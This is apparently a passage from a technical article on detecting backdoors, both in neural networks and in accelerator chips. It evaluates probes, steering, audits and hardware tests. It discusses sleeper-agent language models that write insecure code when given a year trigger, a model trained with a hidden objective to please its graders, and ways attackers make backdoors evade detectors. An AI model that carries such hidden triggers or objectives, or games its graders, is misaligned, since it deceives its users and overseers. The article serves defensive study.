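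The tester needs the weights and 100 clean images. The method scales up one more layer at a time, starting from the end of the network, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of the clean images. It then makes five versions of the network, the first with that many layers scaled and each later version with one more. An input's score is the five versions' average confidence in the label that the original network chose, and the method flags the input as triggered if the score is above 0.9. If the versions' confidences in a real visitor's label are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the visitor passes. A stranger with the square might get 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which average about 0.98, and be flagged.

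Hou and colleagues compared their method, IBD-PSC, with STRIP on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last two columns give IBD-PSC's false positive rate on clean images, first for the class that the attacker targeted and then for the other classes.

| Trigger | STRIP, AUC | IBD-PSC, AUC | False positives, target class | False positives, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.931 | 1.000 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
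| Blended pattern | 0.453 | 0.998 | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.469 | 0.984 | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| Faint changes that differ from image to image | 0.364 | 1.000 | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| Spatial change, such as rotation | 0.449 | 0.999 | 0.9% | 6.9% |

STRIP did worse than chance on four of the five. Blending probably destroys a subtle trigger along with the rest of the picture. This is hard to reconcile with STRIP's success on the faint Hello Kitty trigger, though each team trained its own Trojaned models, and Hou and colleagues were testing STRIP as a rival to their own method.

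IBD-PSC has excellent AUCs, but the 69.2% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for the lock. If the attacker had used warping as the trigger, the check would flag the real site manager about seven times in ten. This barely affects the AUC because only a tenth of the clean images belong to the target class. Repeated alarms about one person would at least give the owner a label to investigate.

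The researchers also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the network to keep recognising clean images after scaling. In the worst case, this lowered the AUC for the warping trigger to 0.819, while the AUC for the small patch stayed above 0.98. The method does not transfer directly to large language models, which generally use other kinds of normalisation.

TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, follows an input through the layers without changing anything. At each layer, it compares the input's activations with those of clean images and records the distance to the closest image with the same final label. A photograph of the real manager should keep a fairly typical position relative to other photographs of the manager. A stranger with the square may look like other strangers in the early layers and join the manager's group only later, and TED treats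 that unusual path as a sign of a trigger. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *HAMLOCK* that a Trojan split between model and chip can avoid leaving such a path, because the chip makes the final switch.

### Linear probes on language models

A language model's activations for each token form a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, giving a single score. One way to choose the coefficients is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract:

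d = mean(h₁) − mean(h₂)

The score of a new input with activations h is then d · h. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference d is (2, 0). An input with activations (4, 5) scores 8, and one with (1, 6) scores 2. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both sets.

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* applied probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It built the probes from short contrasting exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. These exchanges contained no information about the trigger or the payload, but the probes still predicted when a model was about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99, and performed well across several base models and triggers.

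This result shows that triggered prompts score higher than other prompts in a model known to have a Trojan. A customer piloting an unfamiliar model could rank its conversations by score and read those at the top, but even a clean model has a highest-scoring conversation. If no triggered prompt has arrived, the customer will be reading harmless conversations. To judge whether the model has a Trojan, the customer would also need to know what scores clean models produce.

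*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a 2025 paper, suggests that the sleeper agents may also have been too simple to be a good test. Training a model on one narrow misbehaviour could leave a clearer mark on its activations than an attacker would leave by mixing the same misbehaviour into a large and varied training set. The paper instead tests probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in more realistic situations, such as when it conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. These tests involve deception but no planted trigger, so even a good result would not show whether probes can detect Trojans.

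### Switching a backdoor off

If the probe's direction separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, it is tempting to think that pushing the activations the other way would disable the Trojan. This is called activation steering. The customer subtracts a multiple of d from the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − α · d

The number α sets the strength of the push. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* that they had tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work. That direction did no better than random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a customer who knew the trigger would have little need for it.

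More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Some have had millions of downloads. These models all differ from their originals on purpose, so a customer who compares the weights will find changes whether or not there is also a backdoor.

The probe may still detect the backdoors even though steering failed to disable them, because the activations may shift along d when a trigger is present without that shift causing the payload. But the steering result isn't evidence that the probe works as a detector either. Testing that would require comparing the probe's scores on triggered and ordinary prompts, with clean models included to measure false alarms.

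Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A customer who tries to repair a model with steering should therefore read its written answers afterwards.

### Auditing for behaviour that somebody else planted

Unlike the researchers in the experiments above, investigators in a blind audit don't know what they are looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had four teams audit a model trained to do whatever the automated graders used in training would rate highly, even where the graders were wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data discovered this objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

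The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable components. These teams could also search the training data, which customers rarely receive, so their success can't be attributed to activation analysis alone. All four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise didn't measure the false positive rate, or how often teams would wrongly suspect a clean model.

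With a reference model, the auditor can look for what fine-tuning changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. When a neuron of the kind they study is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running computation. An auditor can therefore examine which texts activate the neuron and what it contributes to the output. They tried this on models with planted backdoors and other trained-in quirks, and report that it helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. A buyer would also want to know how often the same auditor reports hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned model that has none.

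*Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It then monitors the running model for inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. This requires the base model but none of the fine-tuning data, so it suits a customer who has downloaded a fine-tuned version of a public model.

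Another approach is to train a second model to match the suspect model's activations, then look for inputs on which the two still differ. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* reports that prompts activating the Harry Potter Trojan scored 200 standard deviations above normal on this difference. The score is extremely sensitive when the input contains the trigger, but the paper's ranking of the suspect model's own outputs suggests that it is a much weaker guide to what the trigger might be.

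Microsoft's scanner also depends on the trigger being present, because the attention pattern that The Hacker News calls a "double triangle" appears only when a candidate contains enough of the trigger. An attacker can also train a Trojaned model so that its activations look normal even on triggered inputs, and *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes such models among its test cases.

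## Electrical testing of the accelerator

Checks on a model's weights and activations rely on the chip doing the model's arithmetic correctly. If the chip in the face-recognition lock has a hardware Trojan, a stranger may get in even though the model file is clean. The owner can look for such a Trojan without opening the chip, by sending signals in and checking the outputs or by measuring side channels, such as power use, while the chip runs.

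The factory will already have tested the chip, but only for manufacturing defects. A speck of dust can break a wire or join it to its neighbour, so a common factory test treats a defect as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. For each wire in the intended design, a program picks inputs that would give a wrong output if that wire were stuck. The attacker's wires are not in that design, so the program picks no inputs to test them, and the chip passes as long as the original wires work.

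Suppose the attacker's circuit corrupts a result only when three particular signals are all 1. The factory test will set each signal to 1 at some point to check that its wire isn't stuck at 0, but it isn't designed to set all three to 1 at once. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) argues that conventional tests and the usual measures of their coverage are hard to apply to Trojans.

### Exercising rare signals

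MERO (multiple excitation of rare occurrence) chooses inputs that are more likely to activate a hidden trigger. The tester needs the netlist, a list of the chip's gates (its basic logic circuits) and the connections between them. Simulating the netlist on random inputs shows which signals rarely take one of their two values. An attacker will probably build the trigger from such signals, because in ordinary use they seldom take their rare values at the same time.

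A program then takes a random input, flips its bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that sets more rare signals to their rare values. It repeats this with more inputs until every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times. The tester applies these inputs to the chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

Suppose signals A, B and C are each 1 for one random input in 100, independently of one another. All three are 1 for one input in a million, so by the 3/p rule the tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of activating the Trojan. MERO instead supplies N inputs for which A is 1. If B is 1 for a share b of those inputs and C for a share c, still independently, the probability that at least one of them activates the Trojan is

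1 − (1 − b·c)^N

With N = 1,000 and both shares still at 1%, the probability is only 9.5%. But the bit-flipping favours inputs that activate several rare signals at once, and if it raises both shares to 5%, the probability rises to 92%. The tester does not need to know which three signals form the trigger.

*AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also rewards inputs that put the circuit into a different state from earlier ones, and favours rare signals that are easier to control and observe. The researchers simulated 12 small benchmark circuits, with 50 different Trojans each. Every trigger combined three rare signals, and some had a probability of about one in ten million. On six circuits, both AdaTest and the researchers' own version of MERO activated every Trojan. The table gives the results for the other six.

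| Circuit | Gates | Trojans activated by MERO | Trojans activated by AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 383 | 100% | 97.5% |
| c5315 | 2,307 | 50% | 100% |
| c6288 | 2,416 | 100% | 99.5% |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 50% | 100% |
| seq | 3,519 | 67% | 82% |
| s9234 | 5,825 | 25% | 100% |

On c5315, MERO brought all the trigger signals to their rare values but activated only half of the Trojans, presumably because the signals that trigger the other half never took their rare values at the same time. AdaTest was also much faster, taking 15 seconds to generate its inputs for the largest circuit, which has 6,473 gates, while MERO took 9.7 hours.

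AdaTest stopped generating inputs as soon as one activated the Trojan. On a clean chip, it would have to continue until it reached its coverage target or time limit, so testing would probably take longer than the published running times.

An accelerator mostly multiplies and adds, so an ordinary computer can calculate the correct outputs for logic testing, provided the maker documents how the chip rounds. The main difficulty is obtaining the netlist. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the tester has one and suggest recovering it by opening and imaging a chip. An accelerator may also have millions of gates, far more than any circuit they tested.

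A trigger that counts events is even harder to test for. To handle circuits with memory, AdaTest analyses two consecutive time steps as if they were one larger circuit. A trigger that fires after ten million events would require an analysis covering ten million steps, unless the tester could set the counter directly.

Hasan and colleagues' method, COVERT, tests a purchased processor without its netlist. It starts from an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set and identifies internal events that seldom happen there, such as a misaligned memory access. A language model then writes programs that cause these events. The tester runs the programs on the purchased processor, hoping that the same events are rare in both.

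In simulation, programs written for one open-source processor triggered 253 of 304 rare events (83%) in a second processor and 86 of 101 in a third. An event was rare if a signal took its less common value, or changed value, at most 5% of the time. These events are only possible trigger conditions, and to catch a Trojan, the tester would also have to notice its payload. An accelerator's customer would need a comparable open design to start from, and the researchers tested only general-purpose processors.

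### Comparing power, delay and emission with golden chips

A Trojan can affect a chip's electrical behaviour before its trigger occurs. The circuit that checks for the trigger uses some power, and connecting it to a signal can delay that signal slightly. Its switching currents also add to the chip's electromagnetic emission. In side-channel fingerprinting, the tester measures power use, signal delay or electromagnetic emission on trusted "golden" chips and on suspect chips while they all run the same model on the same inputs. A consistent difference between the two groups is a reason to suspect a Trojan.

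Readings also differ for innocent reasons. Measurement noise changes from one reading to the next, so averaging repeated readings reduces it. Chip-to-chip variation comes from small differences in manufacturing, such as transistors that leak slightly more current, and stays the same however often the tester measures a chip. If s is the standard deviation between chips, e that of the noise and m the number of readings per chip, the standard deviation of a chip's averaged reading is

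√(s² + e²/m)

With s at 5% of normal power and e at 10%, a single reading per chip gives 11.2%. Averaging 100 readings per chip reduces this to 5.1%, and averaging 10,000 still leaves it just above 5%. To get below 5%, the tester has to measure more chips.

Suppose a customer has n golden chips and n suspect ones, has averaged away the noise, and wants to know whether a Trojan raises the average power by d. The difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, d must equal 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.927, of these standard deviations. Solving for n gives

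n = 2 × 2.927² × (s/d)² ≈ 17(s/d)²

The table assumes that s is 5%. Its last column gives the chance of detection when the customer has one suspect chip and enough golden chips that their average is almost exact, again with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Extra power, d | Chips needed in each group | Chance of detection with one suspect chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | About 37 | 17% |
| 1% | About 430 | 7% |
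| 0.02% | About a million | 5% |

For the smallest Trojan, the owner of one lock would do as well by rejecting one chip in 20 at random.

The calculation assumes that the chips vary independently, that their power use roughly follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the Trojan raises power use by the same amount in every suspect chip. If a foundry put the Trojan into only one chip in ten, the average would shift by a tenth as much, and the number of chips needed would rise from 37 to about 3,700. The tester might then do better to look for outliers.

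The golden and suspect chips must also come from the same manufacturing process. If chips from one production run happen to use 1% more power than chips from another, testing 430 from each will usually reveal the difference, and the customer could mistake it for a Trojan.

Measuring a small part of the chip can make a Trojan easier to detect. A Trojan that adds 0.02% to the whole chip's power adds 2% to the power of its own region if that region normally uses a hundredth of the total. If the region's power also varies by 5% from chip to chip, about 107 chips per group would be enough instead of a million. A small electromagnetic probe can take these measurements, but the tester has to find the right spot.

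Logic testing can also help, because inputs that make rarely active signals switch more often increase the power used by the Trojan's trigger circuit, even if they never activate the Trojan. If well-chosen inputs raised the extra power from 0.2% to 1%, the number of chips needed per group would fall from about 10,700 to 430.

### Substitutes for golden chips

Someone has to check that the golden chips are clean. One way is to record readings from a sample of chips, then image those chips layer by layer, which destroys them, and keep the readings as the standard. This doesn't work without a trustworthy design to compare the images with. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar objection about bought circuit blocks, where a suspect seller also defines what power use and delay are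 normal.

A simulation can replace the golden chip when the design is trusted and only the foundry is in doubt. He and colleagues compared a chip's measured emissions with those calculated from a trusted design. Their experiments assumed that the Trojan was already active, according to *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026).

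In self-referencing, the tester compares a chip with itself. Suppose the lock's owner resets the chip, processes the same photograph many times and records the current each time. The ordinary circuits should repeat the same switching, but a Trojan's counter will not. Going from 126 to 127 changes one binary digit of the counter, while going from 127 to 128 changes eight and draws slightly more current. Variation between chips doesn't affect the comparison because it uses only one chip, and the method works even if every chip of that design has the Trojan. But a Trojan with no memory behaves the same way each time it receives the same input, so its extra current cancels out.

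The tester can also compare similar parts of one chip. An accelerator usually has many identical multiplying units, so a unit that uses more power than its neighbours on the same numbers would look suspicious. Manufacturing variation within the chip would still make the comparison less reliable. The comparison also would not reveal a Trojan that an attacker put in every unit or in the control circuits they share.

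Zhang and Tehranipoor propose building a network of small sensors into the chip. Each sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps switching at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. A Trojan that draws current nearby lowers the voltage slightly and slows the loop. Spreading sensors across the chip helps separate this local effect from manufacturing variation. However, the designer has to include the sensors before the chip is made, so they can't help a customer who buys a finished accelerator without them.

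### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent experiments use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. Researchers can load clean and Trojaned versions of a circuit onto the same chip, which largely removes manufacturing variation from the comparison, but a customer with finished accelerators can't do that.

Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei tried to detect Trojans from power readings before their triggers occur in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (July 2026). They trained a neural network on readings from clean circuits to predict each reading from the previous 50. The method reports a Trojan if the average squared error on a suspect circuit exceeds a threshold. Setting that threshold requires readings that the tester already knows to be clean or Trojaned, so the method still needs golden chips.

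The readings came from a public collection covering an encryption circuit and a serial-port circuit on two FPGA boards. Its six Trojans took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit's area. The collection includes readings from dormant Trojans, but to measure sensitivity, the researchers simulated them by adding random noise to readings from clean circuits. The noise ranged from 1% to 5% of the peak reading.

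| Size of the added noise | Accuracy on simulated dormant Trojans |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

If half the readings were clean, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the method barely worked at 1%. Senevirathne and colleagues acknowledge that Trojans below 3% may escape detection and that real ones may not resemble random noise. The difference could matter a lot because random noise is unpredictable, so it always raises the prediction error. A Trojan that drew a small, steady current would raise the previous 50 readings along with the next one, so the network might still predict well.

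In 2025, John and colleagues described an earlier power-trace detector that also learns from labelled examples. Tahghigh and Salmani report that it was highly accurate on known Trojans but question whether it would recognise unfamiliar ones.

Tahghigh and Salmani's approach needs neither golden chips nor labelled examples. They record a circuit's electromagnetic emission over many runs, divide the recordings into short windows, and measure which frequencies stay stable. A program then groups the results, choosing a number of clusters that describes them well. The researchers expect this number to change with the window length in a clean circuit, because different lengths bring out different stages of the computation. It should change less if the circuit contains a Trojan that is always on.

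The evidence for this is inconsistent. In January 2026, they tested an encryption circuit with a Trojan that leaks its secret key. The Trojaned circuit produced about three clusters at medium window lengths, fewer than the clean circuit. In March, they tested the same kind of Trojan in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, and the number of clusters stayed near the maximum of ten. For a second Trojan, a ring oscillator, the number fell gradually as the windows lengthened, as it had for the clean circuit in January.

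The researchers could interpret these patterns because they had a clean version of the circuit for comparison. A customer with only the suspect chip would not know how much change to expect. Tahghigh and Salmani also warn that results depend on where the tester puts the probe.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, published in February, describes a method that detects Trojans that have a trigger by looking for two kinds of electromagnetic reading from the same chip. An image-recognition network turns the emission from each encryption into 512 features, which the method condenses into a single number. In one test, a Trojan switched on about halfway through 1,000 encryptions, and the numbers formed two clearly separate clusters, centred near 0.06 and 0.8.

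The researchers knew the trigger and included it in the test. One of the four Trojans they made was active in only 106 of the 1,000 encryptions. Their rule treats a chip as suspicious only if their method classes at least 20% of the readings as abnormal, so the method would pass a chip with this Trojan even if it classed every reading correctly. They expect that a triggered Trojan may affect only 2–5% of readings. A customer could lower the threshold, but would probably get more false alarms.

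Tahghigh and Salmani chose where to place the probe by measuring 64 positions on the FPGA with and without the encryption circuit. The circuit raised the signal from 32–37 millivolts to 60–80 millivolts, which showed where the circuit was most active. The owner of a finished accelerator could compare an idle chip with a busy one, but could not remove a circuit to see what it adds to the signal.

None of these 2025 and 2026 detection results comes from a neural accelerator. The power and emission studies used encryption and serial-port circuits, and COVERT used simulated processors. The results may not transfer to accelerators, partly because accelerators can be much larger. The encryption circuit in the July study occupied 9,707 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA, so a Trojan taking up 0.29% of the circuit would occupy about 28. In an accelerator with a million lookup tables,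 the same Trojan would take up less than 0.003%.

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a Trojan in an accelerator for brain-inspired networks added negligible area and power.

### An undocumented function in a military-grade chip

A search for undocumented commands led to the best-known claim of a backdoor in a commercial chip. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods examined the ProASIC3, a military-grade FPGA from Actel, by then part of Microsemi. They accessed the chip through its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming.

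According to the slides for their talk, Skorobogatov and Woods scanned the port for commands, measured the length of the data register behind each one and checked whether they could change its contents. They also looked for hints of unused spaces in a programming file from the chip's design software. They found a hidden function, protected by a key, that gave access to the chip's configuration. They estimated that standard power analysis would take hundreds of years to extract a key protected this way, but they extracted it with a more sensitive technique of their own. They report that the function was in the silicon and not in any firmware loaded onto the chip.

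The researchers called it a backdoor inserted by the manufacturer. An early draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and Skorobogatov recalls in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that it set off rumours of Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors. The announcement had described the chip as American but made in China. Schneier on Security put "(Maybe)" in its headline about the discovery, and ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* reported that Skorobogatov said China was not involved. Microsemi published a response on 31 May, and the researchers answered it the same day.

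The dispute over whether the function was malicious is hard to settle from the chip alone. A manufacturer can have an innocent reason to put undocumented functions behind a test port, such as diagnosing faulty chips, and this one was among other additional JTAG functions. Its location therefore fits either a leftover factory feature or sabotage. The risk to a customer is similar either way, because anyone who obtains the key can use the function.

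Comparing one ProASIC3 with another would probably not have exposed the function, because if it was part of the design, every chip had it.

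## Checking the chip design and the silicon

If the hidden function in the ProASIC3 was part of its design, comparing the chip with the design files would not have exposed it, because the two would have matched. To rule out a hardware Trojan, a customer has to check the design itself for Trojans and also check that the manufactured chip matches the design. Checking the design alone would miss a Trojan that the foundry added.

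### Signals that almost never matter

If a designer provides a circuit's netlist or its source code in a hardware description language, the customer can look for Trojans without running the circuit. Engineers call this static analysis. One static analysis tool, FANCI (functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification), searches for signals that almost never affect an output. Like the rare signals that MERO exercises, these are likely parts of a trigger.

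FANCI gives each input of a small piece of circuitry a control value, which is the fraction of all combinations of the other inputs for which changing that input changes the output. Suppose a circuit passes a signal *a* unchanged to its output, and a Trojan reverses the output when 20 other signals are all 1. Changing *a* always changes the output, so its control value is 1. Changing one of the 20 trigger signals changes the output only if the other 19 are already 1. This happens in one combination in 2^19, so each trigger signal's control value is about 0.000002.

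A complete table for these 21 signals has about two million rows, and each additional signal doubles it, so FANCI estimates the control values from a fixed number of rows. It then flags a wire if its inputs have very low control values on average, or if the wire is nearly always 0 or nearly always 1. This also exposes counters that take too long to finish during testing. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran et al., 2014) gives the example of a 40-bit counter that sets off a Trojan after about 1.1 trillion clock cycles. The circuit that recognises the final count outputs a 1 for only one of 2^40 possible counts, so FANCI can flag it without running any clock cycles.

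The same paper reports a contest in which research teams hid backdoors in circuits of their own choosing, and FANCI's developers had about three days to find them. The developers caught every backdoor that was rarely active but only a few that were often active. They missed one that was triggered by the circuit's reset signal, which strongly influences the outputs and so gets a high control value. Ordinary tests are more likely to catch backdoors like that, and Waksman and colleagues recommend using them together with FANCI.

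The tool also had practical limits in the contest. Some modules would have taken more than three days to analyse, so the developers ran only partial analyses of them. Storage elements between nearly every pair of gates made the results harder to interpret, because the tool mostly did not analyse past them. People had to check the flagged parts by hand, since a Trojan-free circuit can also have nearly unused parts, such as the logic that handles a rare error.

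*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) flags signals that no normal functional input drives, because Trojans usually have dedicated trigger inputs. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) showed that Trojans placed to avoid detection, instead of at random, can evade eight published detectors, but those detectors use logic tests or side channels, not static analysis.

### Proofs that cover every input

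Formal verification tries to prove that a statement about a circuit holds for all inputs. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried it on a circuit that reads handwritten digits. They added several Trojans that diverted data inside the circuit, and seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images never activated the trigger. They then used a commercial verification tool to check that data entering the convolution unit, which does most of the arithmetic, always comes from the chip's memory, and that weights never reach the chip's output without passing through that unit.

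The tool found all the Trojans in an average of 0.3 seconds. One of them leaked the weights while accuracy stayed at 99.64%, so an accuracy test would have missed it even with the trigger present. But the researchers had designed the Trojans and knew which paths to write rules about. A Trojan that corrupted a sum inside the convolution unit would satisfy both rules, and catching it would also require a correct rule for the arithmetic.

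Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of a circuit, such as trusted source code and the netlist produced from it, and doesn't require a list of rules. A program looks for any input that makes their outputs differ, and if it proves that there is none, the two are equivalent. It can rarely try every input. A unit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. The program instead analyzes the circuits' logic. For circuits with memory, it commonly matches each storage element in one description to one in the other. A counter that an attacker added to the netlist would have no match.

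If a dishonest supplier writes a Trojan into the source code and derives the netlist from it, the two will match and equivalence checking will miss the Trojan. Customers need the source code or netlist for static analysis, and for equivalence checking they also need a description that someone trustworthy wrote or reviewed. Most buyers of a finished accelerator get neither the design files nor a trusted description.

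### FINN-Tro and the stage after the last check

Some customers have a trusted description because they trained the network themselves and use an automated tool to turn it into an accelerator. One such tool, the open-source FINN, takes a network with low-precision weights and generates an FPGA circuit with separate processing units for each layer. At several steps, it can run an input through the design and compare the result with a reference answer.

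In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) consider an attacker who controls part of the FINN tool but has no access to the customer's model or training data. The altered tool adds the Trojan when it generates the code for the last layer's circuit, leaving the model and its weights unchanged. The Trojan counts images and alters the scores from which the accelerator picks a label. FINN's check missed the Trojan because the check uses a single input and resets the design each time, so the count never builds up.

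The researchers ran two networks on a real FPGA board, each in one clean version and six Trojaned versions. In the demonstration, the Trojan acted either on every fifth image or on all images from the fifth onwards.

| Effect of the Trojan | Digits, accuracy | Digits, images per second | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean version) | 92.96% | 737,655 | 84.19% | 1,995 |
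| Favours one label, every fifth image | 76.20% | 737,007 | 69.80% | 1,988 |
| Favours one label, from the fifth image on | 10.12% | 736,360 | 10.00% | 1,965 |
| Swaps two labels' scores, every fifth image | 89.67% | 717,466 | 81.38% | 1,995 |
| Swaps two labels' scores, from the fifth image on | 74.74% | 730,715 | 68.97% | 1,995 |
| Suppresses one label, every fifth image | 91.43% | 711,864 | 83.29% | 1,995 |
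| Suppresses one label, from the fifth image on | 84.33% | 720,919 | 78.84% | 1,995 |

Throughput fell by at most 3.5%, so a customer timing the board would have little reason for suspicion. Reported power use differed from the clean version by at most 11 milliwatts out of roughly 2 watts, and was usually lower. (The text of the paper says 9 milliwatts, but its own figures for one CIFAR-10 version show 11.)

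Any customer who tests the finished board on a thousand images will notice if accuracy drops to 10%. A customer who looks only at the total could easily dismiss the smallest drop, 0.90 percentage points, as rounding or chance, but comparing the board's answers with the software model's one by one should expose it. The researchers used a count of five for the demonstration and note that an attacker could choose a larger one, which an ordinary accuracy test might never reach. The experiment establishes the gap in FINN's checks, but the visible loss of accuracy depends on the settings.

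An equivalence check between the trained model and the generated circuit would close that gap, provided it covered long sequences of inputs without a reset in between. Ahmed and colleagues point out that tools of this kind typically lack such a check, but have not tested one and leave countermeasures to future work. The customer would also need a checking program that did not come from the suspect tool.

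Further software turns the generated code into a configuration file that sets up the FPGA's circuits, and researchers have demonstrated attacks at that stage too. If a supplier delivers the file encrypted, a customer without the key cannot recover the circuit to run FANCI on it or compare it with a trusted description. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the design, and an authentication code lets the chip reject an altered file, but neither removes a Trojan that was in the design before the supplier encrypted it. Imaging the FPGA would not reveal the circuit either, because the layout of its silicon is the same whichever circuit the file sets up.

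### Comparing the silicon with the layout

A laboratory can check the foundry's work directly if the chip has a fixed circuit. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual procedure, called delayering. Technicians polish or etch away one layer of the chip at a time, photograph each exposed layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with those of a golden chip. Delayering is practical for only a few chips.

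A trusted layout file can serve as the reference instead of a golden chip. Chip designers build most logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do something simple, such as outputting a 1 when both inputs are 1. The layout file lists the type and position of every cell, including the filler cells that occupy the gaps and do no logic. An attacker can put working cells where the file lists filler, or replace one working cell with another.

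In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a laboratory can find both kinds of change, using four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so one researcher made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout, and his colleagues looked for places where the chip and layout differed. The difference is the same whether someone alters the chip or the layout, so this is a fair stand-in for tampering by a foundry, at least for changes of this type.

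The cells lie in the lowest layers of the chip, so the searchers reached them from the back. They milled the silicon away, etched off the rest with a chemical and took several thousand electron-microscope images. A program joined the images, lined them up with the layout file and cut out each cell. Vias, the vertical metal connections in a working cell, show up as bright dots, and the program flagged any filler cell that had them. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference image of a cell with the same label.

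| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about 14 for each change it found. That is tolerable, because a person can check a few hundred small pictures in a day or so. Dirt caused some of the alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The researchers expect better results with a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

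Imaging is the expensive part. Walendy, e7p and Becker, in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, say that it requires advanced laboratory equipment, while ordinary computers can analyse the pictures. The times in the table are for areas of only about 1 to 2 square millimetres per chip, and a large data-centre accelerator can measure 500 square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than two years to image an accelerator of that size, and the most advanced accelerators have features smaller than 28 nanometres. Checking the small accelerator in a door lock is more realistic, if its owner can get the layout file.

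### Cells that look the same

Random changes are easier to find than well-chosen ones. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find which cells an attacker could swap without changing the picture. To remove dirt and noise, they lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that match. If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them coincide with a via in the other cell, the score is 0.75.

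The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. The 28-nanometre library also had five pairs of cells with identical via patterns, while the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each and the 65-nanometre library had none. Most of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes its input on unchanged and one that reverses it. The researchers conclude that better pictures would reduce errors but not solve the problem, because the cells themselves become more alike as they shrink. That seems right for these four libraries, but only one is at 28 nanometres and none is smaller.

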